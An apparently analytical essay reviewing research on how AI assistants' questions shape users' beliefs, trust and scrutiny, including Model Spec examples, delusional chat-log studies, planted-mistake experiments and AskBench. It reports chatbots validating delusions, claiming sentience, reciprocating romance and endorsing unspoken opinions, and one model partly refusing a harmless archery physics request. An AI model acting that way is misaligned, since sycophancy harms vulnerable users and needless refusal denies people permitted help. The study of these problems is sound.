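OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) compares two replies to a user who writes, "The newscasters on the TV can read my thoughts." In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant asks whether there have been times when the user was thinking something and the newscasters mentioned nothing related. In the reply marked as a violation, it asks whether the user has noticed it happening more at certain times or on specific channels, which assumes that it does happen.

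Both questions ask for more observations, and both sound interested. The difference lies in what the possible answers commit the user to.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Were there times when they mentioned nothing related? | The user has named evidence against the belief | The user has claimed a perfect match, which further questions can test |
| Does it happen more on specific channels? | The newscasters read thoughts, mostly on some channels | The newscasters read thoughts on every channel alike |

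The approved question gives the user a chance to offer contrary evidence, while the other presupposes the belief and leads the user to add details. Someone who starts watching for differences between channels will probably find some, and their belief will become more elaborate.

The approved question also carries a risk, because a user who answers "no, never" has made a stronger claim than they did at first. The approved reply opens by telling the user that "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link". "Noticed" presupposes that the link exists. The reply softens this by adding that such patterns may be coincidences, but it still concedes more than it needs to.

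The two replies differ in more than their questions. Before asking about channels, the assistant in the bad reply says that the belief "makes perfect sense" and that the newscasters really do seem to pick up the user's thoughts, which would be harmful even without a question. The examples are instructions to a model, and OpenAI reports no test of how either reply affects people.

In a second example, the user says that the newscasters are causing them stress and asks for reasons why they might be a target. The request presupposes that the user is being targeted, and any list of reasons would accept that. Although the question about contrary evidence could help test the belief, OpenAI rates it as having "minor issues" here because it ignores the user's distress. In the preferred reply, the assistant asks no questions. It says it can't tell the user why newscasters would single them out, mentions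 that stress can cause such experiences, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers real conversations of this kind from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message.

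None of the 28 codes is specifically for questions, so a question counts only when it fits another code. For example, the code for a chatbot implying that it is sentient includes questions such as "Why do I feel angry?", because they assume the chatbot has feelings. The researchers thus treat a question's presupposition as a kind of claim, but they don't report how often chatbots made claims this way.

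The paper's examples show the pattern. In one, a user suggested that an inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience in an AI. The chatbot called the idea a huge potential angle for research and asked whether they should explore it more deeply. Whether the user accepted or declined, the idea's importance would go unchallenged. In another, a chatbot asked what the user needed as they prepared. The user said they needed to reach a woman they said they had met twice since her death. By asking, the chatbot accepted the user's mission and drew out more of it. But this user evidently held the belief already, so the exchange can't show that the question deepened it.

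The chatbots also adopted users' frames. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 2.3 times the baseline.

#### Which messages went with longer conversations

For each code, the researchers estimated how the rest of the conversation differed in length when a message had that code:

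*log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + c × (share of the conversation already over)*

A value of 0.7 for *b* means that about twice as many messages followed. Romantic interest showed roughly this pattern, as already noted, and a chatbot's claims to sentience were associated with an increase of over 50%. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot expressed friendship, overstated its abilities or described the user's ideas as having grand significance.

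Some of these codes are much more reliable than others. In a comparison of 20 messages per code, the Gemini model's labels closely matched those of human annotators for the chatbot's romantic interest and claims to sentience, with kappa scores of about 0.9. For friendship expressed by the chatbot, kappa was 0.03, barely better than chance. Of the 13 messages the model labeled as expressing grand significance, the annotators confirmed only 4.

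The results are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, and the method could produce them even if no message prolonged a conversation. Suppose a user has one romantic role-play of 1,000 messages and ten chats of 20 messages about spreadsheets. A message halfway through the role-play is followed by 500 more, and one halfway through a spreadsheet chat by 10. The calculation would link romance with conversations fifty times as long, although the user may have set aside a weekend for the role-play. The sample also includes only people who came to harm, and one of them wrote or received almost a third of the messages. The sample is therefore good evidence of what such conversations contain, but not of what caused them.

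### Going along with the chatbot

People without delusions can also accept a chatbot's description of what they mean. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025; published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans. One group answered questions in their own words, and a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. Three people then independently coded a sample of 100 answers to each question.

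| Topic | Respondents who said yes to the chatbot's category | Categories that most human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reason for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, people's tendency to say yes whatever the question. Part of the gap could also arise because respondents know what they meant, while coders see only what they typed. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10–40% of answers. It seems unlikely that so many vague answers had a clear meaning that the chatbot happened to guess.

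The practical damage was small. Ordinary survey questions produced a similar overall distribution of categories, and people who rejected a category often picked a closely related one. An assistant's guess about a person's motives could matter more. If the would-be baker complains about long hours and the assistant asks, "So you're burnt out?", a polite yes may determine the rest of the advice.

In another group, the chatbot asked respondents to say more. Their answers became more specific and included more reasons, but didn't seem to introduce new concepts. This fits the third step of the mechanism, in which a request for detail leads the user to fill in a frame but gives them no reason to reconsider it.

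#### Choosing from the options on offer

A question can also limit people by listing the possible answers. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (Chan, Gharat and colleagues, 2026), 40 people set up 233 reminders by talking to a smart-home assistant. The assistant regularly asked whether to remind them "just this once, or every time". Participants often kept to those two options, even when they needed something more specific, such as a reminder that depended on what else had happened.

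Many users also wanted a reminder to turn off the stove before leaving the house. When the assistant told them it couldn't do that, they often settled for a reminder at a fixed time. Chan and colleagues conclude that users tend to accommodate a system's constraints rather than challenge them. That is a little harsh, since there isn't much point in arguing with a program that says it can't do something.

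The researchers then improved the assistant and tested it with ten new people. Reminders set for a fixed time fell from 71% of all reminders to 48%. For food left in a microwave, the assistant now asked questions such as whether to remind the user when the microwave finished or at a specific time. The share of reminders based on a sequence of events, such as the microwave stopping and its door staying shut, rose from 12 of 31 to 7 of 9. This suggests that people's requests depend heavily on the options in the question, even when those options are better. But the new version also used newer models and had more information about the home, so we can't attribute the whole change to the wording.

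#### An interviewer that agrees too early

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 students about AI, and coded all 428 of its turns. Before asking its next question, the chatbot often praised the student's effort, which can encourage people to say more. But it also endorsed opinions the student hadn't settled on.

One student described how companies might use AI to produce data and train new staff. The bot replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes" and might improve accuracy, neither of which the student had said. It then asked about possible downsides. The student named several, including harm to the job market, and the bot agreed with those too.

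Nobody measured whether these endorsements changed anyone's opinion, and the paper gives no count of them. In this case the student showed no sign of being persuaded, perhaps because the bot next asked for the other side of the argument.

### How a question can loosen a frame

The question about downsides is exploratory, and experimental evidence supports using such questions to help people reconsider a fixed view. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People in this situation usually rate the study they agree with as the better one and become more extreme in their views. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but it helped to tell them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed the other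 way.

For the would-be baker, a similar question would be "What would make you decide to stay in your job?" It also has a presupposition, that something could make them stay. But to answer it, the user has to describe the option that "When will you hand in your notice?" leaves out.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also suggests that chatbots are poor at strengthening the views people already hold. Researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the AI failed to strengthen those views even when that was its goal. If deliberate encouragement doesn't work, we might expect a question that merely goes along with a belief to have little effect.

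That expectation may hold for politics but not for other topics. People have usually heard the arguments for their own political side many times, so a chatbot can add little. Someone who has just begun to suspect their newscasters, or just thought of opening a bakery, has a new idea with few details, so each answer could add a good deal to it.

Subtle influence might also stay weak over a longer period if the subject rarely comes up, but someone absorbed in a delusion or a business plan may return to it every day.

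Open persuasion works better in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to GPT-4o moved British participants' opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for reading a message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The extra 3 points could come from questions that drew people in or from arguments that answered their particular objections, and the comparison can't separate the two.

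### What no study has isolated

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole mechanism. Such an experiment would give people assistant replies that differ only in whether the final question assumes their frame, then measure what they believe or decide. The existing studies each change something else as well. The false-memory chatbot reinforced people's answers, the reminder assistant got a better model, and the persuasion experiments tested entire conversations.

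It is also unknown whether the question's presupposition or the user's own words do more to commit the user to a frame. If the presupposition matters more, tapping "March" on a list of months should commit the would-be baker about as much as typing a sentence about it. If the user's own words matter more, as the essay experiment suggests, typing should have the larger effect. An open question such as "How are you feeling about the job?" could then entrench a frame too, provided the user's answer elaborates on it.

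## What clarifying questions do to scrutiny of the answer

Even a clarifying question with no slanted presupposition may lead the user to check the reply less carefully, because once the assistant has asked about something and used the answer, the matter may seem settled. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* by planting mistakes in an assistant's recommendations.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

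The researchers recruited 180 people online, and each judged recommendations for three everyday decisions, such as buying a car, renting a flat or booking a dinner for six. Half got each recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within one week, and the preference was whether to fit it yourself or pay someone to do it. The clarifying questions covered only the preferences.

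Everyone saw one sound recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. Someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might get a recommendation that respected this choice but mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. They could catch the mistake just by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on screen beside the chat.

For people who answered questions, one mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and the other was in the part that no question had. Each of the 18 possible mistakes appeared as often in a covered part as in the uncovered part, so the comparison doesn't depend on some mistakes being easier to spot.

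The researchers assembled the assistant's recommendations, each about 200 words long, from prepared paragraphs instead of having it write them live. They told participants to check the recommendations against the requirements but never mentioned errors. They used broken requirements rather than factual errors because, in a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. The experiment therefore covers mistakes that are relatively easy to catch.

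| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, sound ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Confidence in using it unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 | Yes |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
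| Named the planted mistake in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later said they had noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% | No |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Mental demand of judging the recommendation (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 | No |

General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. But 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final recommendation more. Both results could be right, since people can trust one recommendation more without trusting the assistant more in general.

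The drop in review time is hard to interpret on its own. The clock started when the recommendation arrived, so it left out the time people had already spent thinking about two of the three parts. Some people may have read faster because the topics were familiar.

The evidence on missed mistakes is also weaker than the acceptance rates suggest. A recommendation counted as accepted only if the person wanted no changes, so someone who disliked the choice of restaurant counted as rejecting it even if they had overlooked the mistake. The groups didn't differ significantly on the more direct measures, which were whether people kept the faulty paragraph (57% of cases without questions and 66% with them) and whether they named the mistake. The study may have been too small to detect differences of this size.

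### Mistakes in matters the assistant had asked about

The clearer evidence comes from comparing the two kinds of mistake.

| Faulty recommendations | No questions | Mistake where no question was asked | Mistake where a question was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Faulty paragraph kept | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Mistake named in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

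The last two columns differ significantly in every row except the final one. When the mistake lay outside the topics of the questions, people who had been asked questions named it about as often as the group without questions did, despite having spent less time reading. The extra acceptance was mostly on topics they had just discussed, so the questions don't seem to have made people careless about everything.

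Some people also let a mistake through after noticing it. At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted mistake and asked whether people had spotted it. Those who said they had noticed it had kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, and those who said they had only suspected a problem had kept it 90% of the time. These reports may be unreliable, because a mistake can seem obvious once someone has pointed it out. But they suggest that people need both help finding mistakes and a reason to act on a vague doubt.

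### Feeling understood or getting a better answer

Zheng and colleagues explain the results partly through conversational grounding, which is how people establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. When someone asks a question and uses the answer in their reply, that is normally good evidence that they understood. The user may then treat that part of the task as finished. But the assistant has only shown that it understood the preference, and it may still have broken the requirement.

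The survey answers fit this explanation. People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood, reported fewer criteria to keep track of and saw less need to double-check.

However, people who were asked questions also got better recommendations. Without questions, the researchers picked one of two preference options at random for each of a recommendation's three parts, so the chance of matching all of a person's preferences was one in eight. With questions, two parts always matched, which raised the chance to one in two. It was therefore reasonable for this group to request fewer changes. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%.

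The clarifying questions made people more willing to accept both sound and faulty recommendations, but didn't make them worse overall at telling the two apart. The acceptance rate for sound recommendations was 22 percentage points higher than for faulty ones without the questions, and 24 points higher with them.

Suppose 10 in every 100 recommendations are faulty and people accept them at the rates in the experiment. Without questions, they would accept about 55 sound recommendations and 4 faulty ones. With questions, they would accept about 68 and 5. The extra faulty acceptance may be a fair price when choosing earbuds, but not when choosing a medicine. (These acceptance rates come from an experiment in which two-thirds of the recommendations were faulty. People who rarely meet a mistake might check even less.)

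Personalisation could also explain why mistakes got through where a question had been asked. A paragraph that follows the user's choice may look carefully considered, so the user skims it, while an unwelcome option may get a closer look, which also reveals the mistake. Dislike of the unmatched option alone can't explain the result, because every recommendation that followed a question had two matched paragraphs and one chosen at random. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge their data can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of being asked.

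*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) shows that personalisation can change decisions even when everyone has answered the same questions. In the study, 240 people filled in a questionnaire, ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job or income. In that half, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the participants' rankings moved further towards the AI's. The two groups did not detectably differ in how trustworthy or correct they thought the AI was.

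This resembles the pattern in the clarifying-question experiment, where acceptance rose but general trust didn't. But no ranking of the stocks was objectively right, so a changed ranking doesn't show that someone missed a mistake. The personalised arguments also had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each stock.

#### A design that would separate them

An experiment with three groups could separate the effect of asking from the effect of personalisation. Everyone would state their preferences in a general survey a week before getting recommendations. The first group would get randomly chosen options. The second would get recommendations matched to their survey answers, without the assistant asking any questions. The third would get the same matched recommendations after the assistant had asked about those preferences. All three groups' recommendations would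 contain the same planted mistakes. Comparing how many mistakes the first two groups caught would show the effect of personalisation, and comparing the last two would show the effect of asking.

A further group could test whether believing that a recommendation is personalised is enough to affect scrutiny. In a similar medical experiment, *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023), 85 people had the same fake genetic and skin tests, then used the same sham pain-relief machine. People who believed that the machine had been adjusted to their results reported an 11% drop in pain intensity, compared with 3% for people who believed that the tests had only checked their eligibility. An assistant could likewise give everyone the same recommendation but tell only some of them that their answers had shaped it.

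The form of the questions also needs testing. Zheng and colleagues used fixed questions with two options, each with an advantage and a drawback, and kept only those that two researchers had rated highly. Such a question makes the user weigh one trade-off and gives them no reason to think about the deadline. Asking "When do you need the lock working?" might remind them of it and make a late delivery easier to notice. The requirements also came from invented scenarios, and someone who really needed the lock within a week would probably check more carefully.

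### How questions help, and when they don't

Good clarifying questions still have their ordinary benefits, which researchers have studied most in web search. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people look for information, some with a plain search page and others with clarifying questions above the results. When the task was to find information about Bellevue in Washington State, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

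| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Correct results saved | Session time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 s |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 s |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 s |
| Good only | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 s |

People who saw only good questions were the most satisfied and found the most, but they also took longest. The paper marks none of these differences from the plain search page as statistically significant. A good question repaired the damage from an earlier poor one only slightly at best, although the paper concludes that it can. Satisfaction was 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one and 2.97 where another poor one did.

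An earlier, larger experiment in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) also found that good questions improved search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling questions did harm. The two experiments had different results for middling questions, so an assistant that isn't sure its question is good has little reason to expect a benefit. According to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), specific questions work better than generic ones, and short, ambiguous searches benefit most.

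Good questions can also improve longer pieces of writing. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) asked all participants three questions about a document they wanted, then showed them one version that used their answers and one that didn't. People preferred the version that used their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in 5. Everyone had answered the questions, so being asked can't explain this difference. But the instructions for the version that used the answers also told the model to include "creative original insights", which may have helped it. Among the people who revised their documents afterward, the difference was no longer significant.

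Most of Tix's participants didn't find the questions annoying, and 74% said answering had made them think about their request in new ways. But people who disliked the questions may have left before the survey, since 14 of the 89 requests ended in an unfinished session.

In health conversations, people seem to value clarifying questions but may not want them every time. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people asked two assistants their own health questions. They found the assistant that asked for more context more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference between the two for ease of use, efficiency or future use. That assistant also had a different screen layout, so its questions may not fully explain the higher ratings. In an earlier round, only one of ten people directly answered the assistant's questions,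 partly because the questions were easy to miss in long replies.

Findings on effort are mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average, although some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product they wanted. If an assistant follows such an answer, its reply will look personalised but be wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite Jung, Ho and colleagues (2026), who found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but take more mental effort. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, only 17% of people agreed that answering the two questions was extra effort.

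People may also simply enjoy being asked clarifying questions. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on AI search, describes a study of voice searches in which clarification gave people a better experience even when it didn't improve the system's performance. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a question improved the answer. The studies of search, writing and health also didn't plant mistakes to see whether people would catch them.

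### Making the answer easier to check

Restating the user's fixed requirements beside the answer is evidently not enough on its own to ensure that people catch mistakes. In the experiment with planted mistakes, such a list was already on the screen, and people still accepted about half of the faulty recommendations after answering questions.

The assistant could instead match each requirement to the fact that meets or breaks it. For the smart lock, it could write, "Needed within one week; the bracket takes two weeks to arrive." The user then wouldn't have to find and compare the two facts. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this proposal, and it could backfire if the assistant wrongly marked a requirement as met. They warn that labelling a whole topic as "covered" might make people check it even less.

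They also propose that the assistant check more carefully wherever it has used the answer to a clarifying question. This seems sensible because the assistant can identify those parts, and the extra check takes none of the user's time. For expensive or irreversible decisions, it could also ask the user to compare the plan with their requirements before going ahead. In earlier research that Zheng and colleagues cite, prompts to deliberate reduced people's overreliance on AI advice, but people liked them less. Nobody has shown that such a prompt would offset the effect of a clarifying question.

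## How models, and the rules written for them, differ

How often an assistant asks questions, and which kind, depends partly on who made it. The rules that AI companies publish on the subject are fairly similar. Researchers have found that some models ask many more questions than others, but much of the difference may come from how people use and test the models.

### OpenAI's rules

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec had a guideline called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI said at the time that it wanted models to clarify uncertain details without steering users towards an agenda.

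A guideline is the weakest kind of rule in the Model Spec, because context alone can override it. If a user writes "just give me something quick", the model can skip follow-up questions even though the user didn't mention them. A company that builds a product on the model can also tell it never to ask them.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) treats questions as a way to avoid misunderstanding a task. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. It tells the model to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. It also tells the model not to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This seems sensible because the model can't check the answer, so someone planning harm would lie and everyone else would have to justify themselves.

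OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency, and drops most of the style rules. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

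*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new one, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with the user if they seem likely to regret the request on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email. The model can raise considerations the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. A question such as "Would you still want to send this tomorrow?" would fit that rule, so OpenAI now gives its models a reason to ask some exploratory questions as well as clarifying ones.

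OpenAI also removed a section called "Be curious". Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because curiosity is more than a matter of style. The effect on the number of questions is hard to predict, since the new guidance on reflection could offset the removal.

Another addition may reduce clarifying questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what people want. If the model remembers that a user is vegetarian, it needn't ask about diet before suggesting a restaurant. Mowshowitz reports that the model should use such information silently or naturally where possible, but a silent assumption is hard to correct. A user who started eating fish last year would get worse suggestions without knowing why.

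### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic divides its guidance between a constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have, and a system prompt for each model in the Claude apps. The January 2026 constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. For long tasks, it recommends finding a way to ask someone a question while continuing to work. It also recommends being especially careful just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

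In the constitution, Anthropic also writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they improve our lives, not out of compulsion. This standard allows useful offers to continue but rules out teasers.

The system prompts are more specific. In February 2025, Anthropic told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ask no more than one question per reply, to keep that question short, and not to ask one in every reply. The November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 also preferred a single question, and added that Claude should try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification.

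| Rules | Date | On asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Model Spec | February 2025 | State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system prompt | February 2025 | At most one short question per reply, and not in every reply |
| OpenAI Model Spec | October 2025 | Ask where an action depends on the user's goals, but not about intentions in order to decide whether to refuse |
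| Claude Opus 4.5 system prompt | November 2025 | Try to answer first, and avoid asking more than one question |
| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026 | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous |
| OpenAI Model Spec | October 2026 | Cover several readings if possible, seek clarification as needed, and check if the user may regret the request |

A limit of one question per reply is easy to follow and check, but it is sometimes too low. An assistant booking a restaurant, for example, wastes a turn if it asks for the city and the date in separate replies. OpenAI's "when appropriate" avoids this problem, but it is so vague that almost any amount of questioning could satisfy it.

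Published rules also don't show what a model does. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that its models didn't yet fully follow it.

### The archery example

OpenAI's March 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant shows how two versions of ChatGPT replied to the same request for help calculating trajectories for "a really long-distance archery scenario".

GPT-5.2 Instant first said it couldn't help with hitting a real target at long range. It then offered safe alternatives, gave the basic physics, and asked whether the calculation was for real archery or for a game, a story or learning physics. It added that it could continue with a safe version either way.

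GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for figures, including the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and speed, the distance and the wind. It also worked through an example in which an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second would travel about 845 metres without air resistance, although 200–350 metres is more realistic.

The older model's question looks like the kind that the October 2025 rule forbids, because it follows a partial refusal and asks about the user's purpose. The question also seems to have little value, since the user would get a "safe version" whatever they answered. The newer model's questions are mostly clarifying questions, because the calculation depends on the answers. But someone who has never held a bow may not be able to answer some of them, such as the one about the arrow's mass. The worked example is probably more useful to that person than the list of questions.

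The two models asked nearly the same question, though. GPT-5.3 Instant ended by asking for the distance, the type of bow, and whether the scenario was realistic or fictional, but unlike GPT-5.2 Instant, it had already agreed to help. OpenAI also chose the example to show fewer refusals and disclaimers, and one pair of replies isn't enough to tell how often either model asks about a user's purpose.

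The other examples in the announcement show little change in closing questions. Both models ended an answer about baseball with an offer to explain something further, beginning "If you want, I can also". Both ended their answers to a question about why someone couldn't find love in San Francisco by asking the user what kept going wrong.

### AskBench

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) introduced AskBench, a systematic test of whether models ask for what they need before answering. It contains 800 conversations based on existing exam questions in mathematics, medicine, graduate-level science and general reasoning.

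A language model removed or blurred important details in half of the questions. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The altered version says only that a patient has chest pain. A checklist records the missing details, such as the patient's age and medical history.

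The other half keep all the original facts but add false claims, which the user states confidently. A physics question might include a wrong rule for how long a fast-moving particle survives. Here the checklist contains the claims the assistant has to correct.

Each conversation works as follows:

1. The model under test replies to the altered question.
2. A second model, the judge, decides whether the reply is a question or a final answer.
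3. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for.
4. If it is an answer, the judge compares it with the correct one. The model has to answer by its third reply.

Zhao and colleagues report three main scores. Accuracy is the share of correct final answers. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the model dealt with the whole checklist before answering. The third is the share in which the model asked at least one more question after everything on the checklist was settled.

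| Model | Accuracy, missing details | Coverage | Needless questions | Accuracy, false claims | Coverage | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% | 73.0% | 60.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
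| Qwen trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

On complete questions from the same four sources, Gemini averaged about 93% and GPT-4.1 about 82%. Removing details therefore lowered their scores a lot, and neither model asked enough follow-up questions to make up the difference. Both models are now old, but they were among the strongest of their time, so general ability didn't make them ask enough.

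But the low coverage overstates the problem. Gemini covered the full checklist in only about 12% of conversations but answered almost 57% correctly, so in at least 44% it got the right answer without knowing everything on the list. Some of the details evidently weren't needed. One checklist, for a sick child, includes the child's country of origin, which a doctor may well want to know but might not need to answer a particular exam question.

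#### What the training added

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with rewards based on the checklists. They used group relative policy optimization, as SpeakRL and CLARITI did.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about part of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole checklist | 1.0 |
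| Ends with a correct answer | 1.0 |
| Ends with a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

These numbers encourage the model to ask about everything in a single message, the opposite of Anthropic's one-question rule. They also penalize an early answer twice as heavily as a wrong final one.

When details were missing, the trained model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, higher than Gemini's. A rival method, which uses only a prompt telling the model to ask a set of questions before answering, reached 49.1%. The gains carried over to QuestBench-Math, a set of math problems that each lack one fact, where the trained model's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 53.9%.

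Not all of this improvement comes from better questions. The trained model also improved on complete questions, where there was nothing to ask about, from an average of about 56% to 74%. Some of those results are hard to believe. The version trained on false claims went from 31% to 78% on graduate-level science questions, ahead of GPT-4.1's 70%, although its training covered only mathematics and medicine. One possible explanation is that the trained models learned to write answers that the judge model scores too highly, since the same judge supplied the rewards in training and the scores in the test. However, Zhao and colleagues found in a limited check that other judges largely agreed about which final answers were correct.

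The version of the model trained on false claims corrected more of them than the version trained on missing details (89% against 64%), but it got fewer answers right and asked a needless question in almost half of the conversations. A request with a false claim contains all the facts the model needs, so the best reply usually corrects the claim and answers at once.

A stricter version of AskBench makes this problem worse. It requires the first reply to contain only questions and the second to contain only the answer. Gemini answered immediately in 387 of the 400 conversations with false claims, and its accuracy fell to 1%. The best trained model reached 26%. Zhao and colleagues intended this as a stress test, not a model of normal conversation. For false claims, it seems mainly to measure whether a model follows an unusual format, since Gemini still corrected every false claim in 73.5% of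 conversations.

#### Vague tasks and clear ones

AskBench's main questions all have something wrong with them, so they can't test whether a model avoids asking needless follow-up questions about clear requests. Zhao and colleagues tested this with tasks from an older benchmark, IN3.

| Model | Asked about a vague task | Answered a clear task directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 100% |
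| GPT-4.1 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.7% | 100% |
| Qwen trained on missing details | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen trained on false claims | 100% | 50% |

The untrained Qwen has the best balance here, although it is by far the weakest of the three ordinary models at answering questions. Training made it ask about nearly every vague task, but also about three or four of every eight clear ones. The percentages are all consistent with a test of only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, in which case a single clear task could move the last column by 12.5 points. Still, the pattern is plausible because CollabLLM's training also increased both useful and needless questions.

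### Curiosity rates by model

AskBench covers clarifying questions. The only broad comparison for exploratory questions comes from Borah and colleagues, who calculated the share of each model's questions to users that were curiosity-oriented, excluding problematic or unclear questions. Some of the 21 models are shown below.

| Model | Curiosity-oriented share of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.2% |
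| Claude 2 | 47.9% |
| Claude 1 | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4% |
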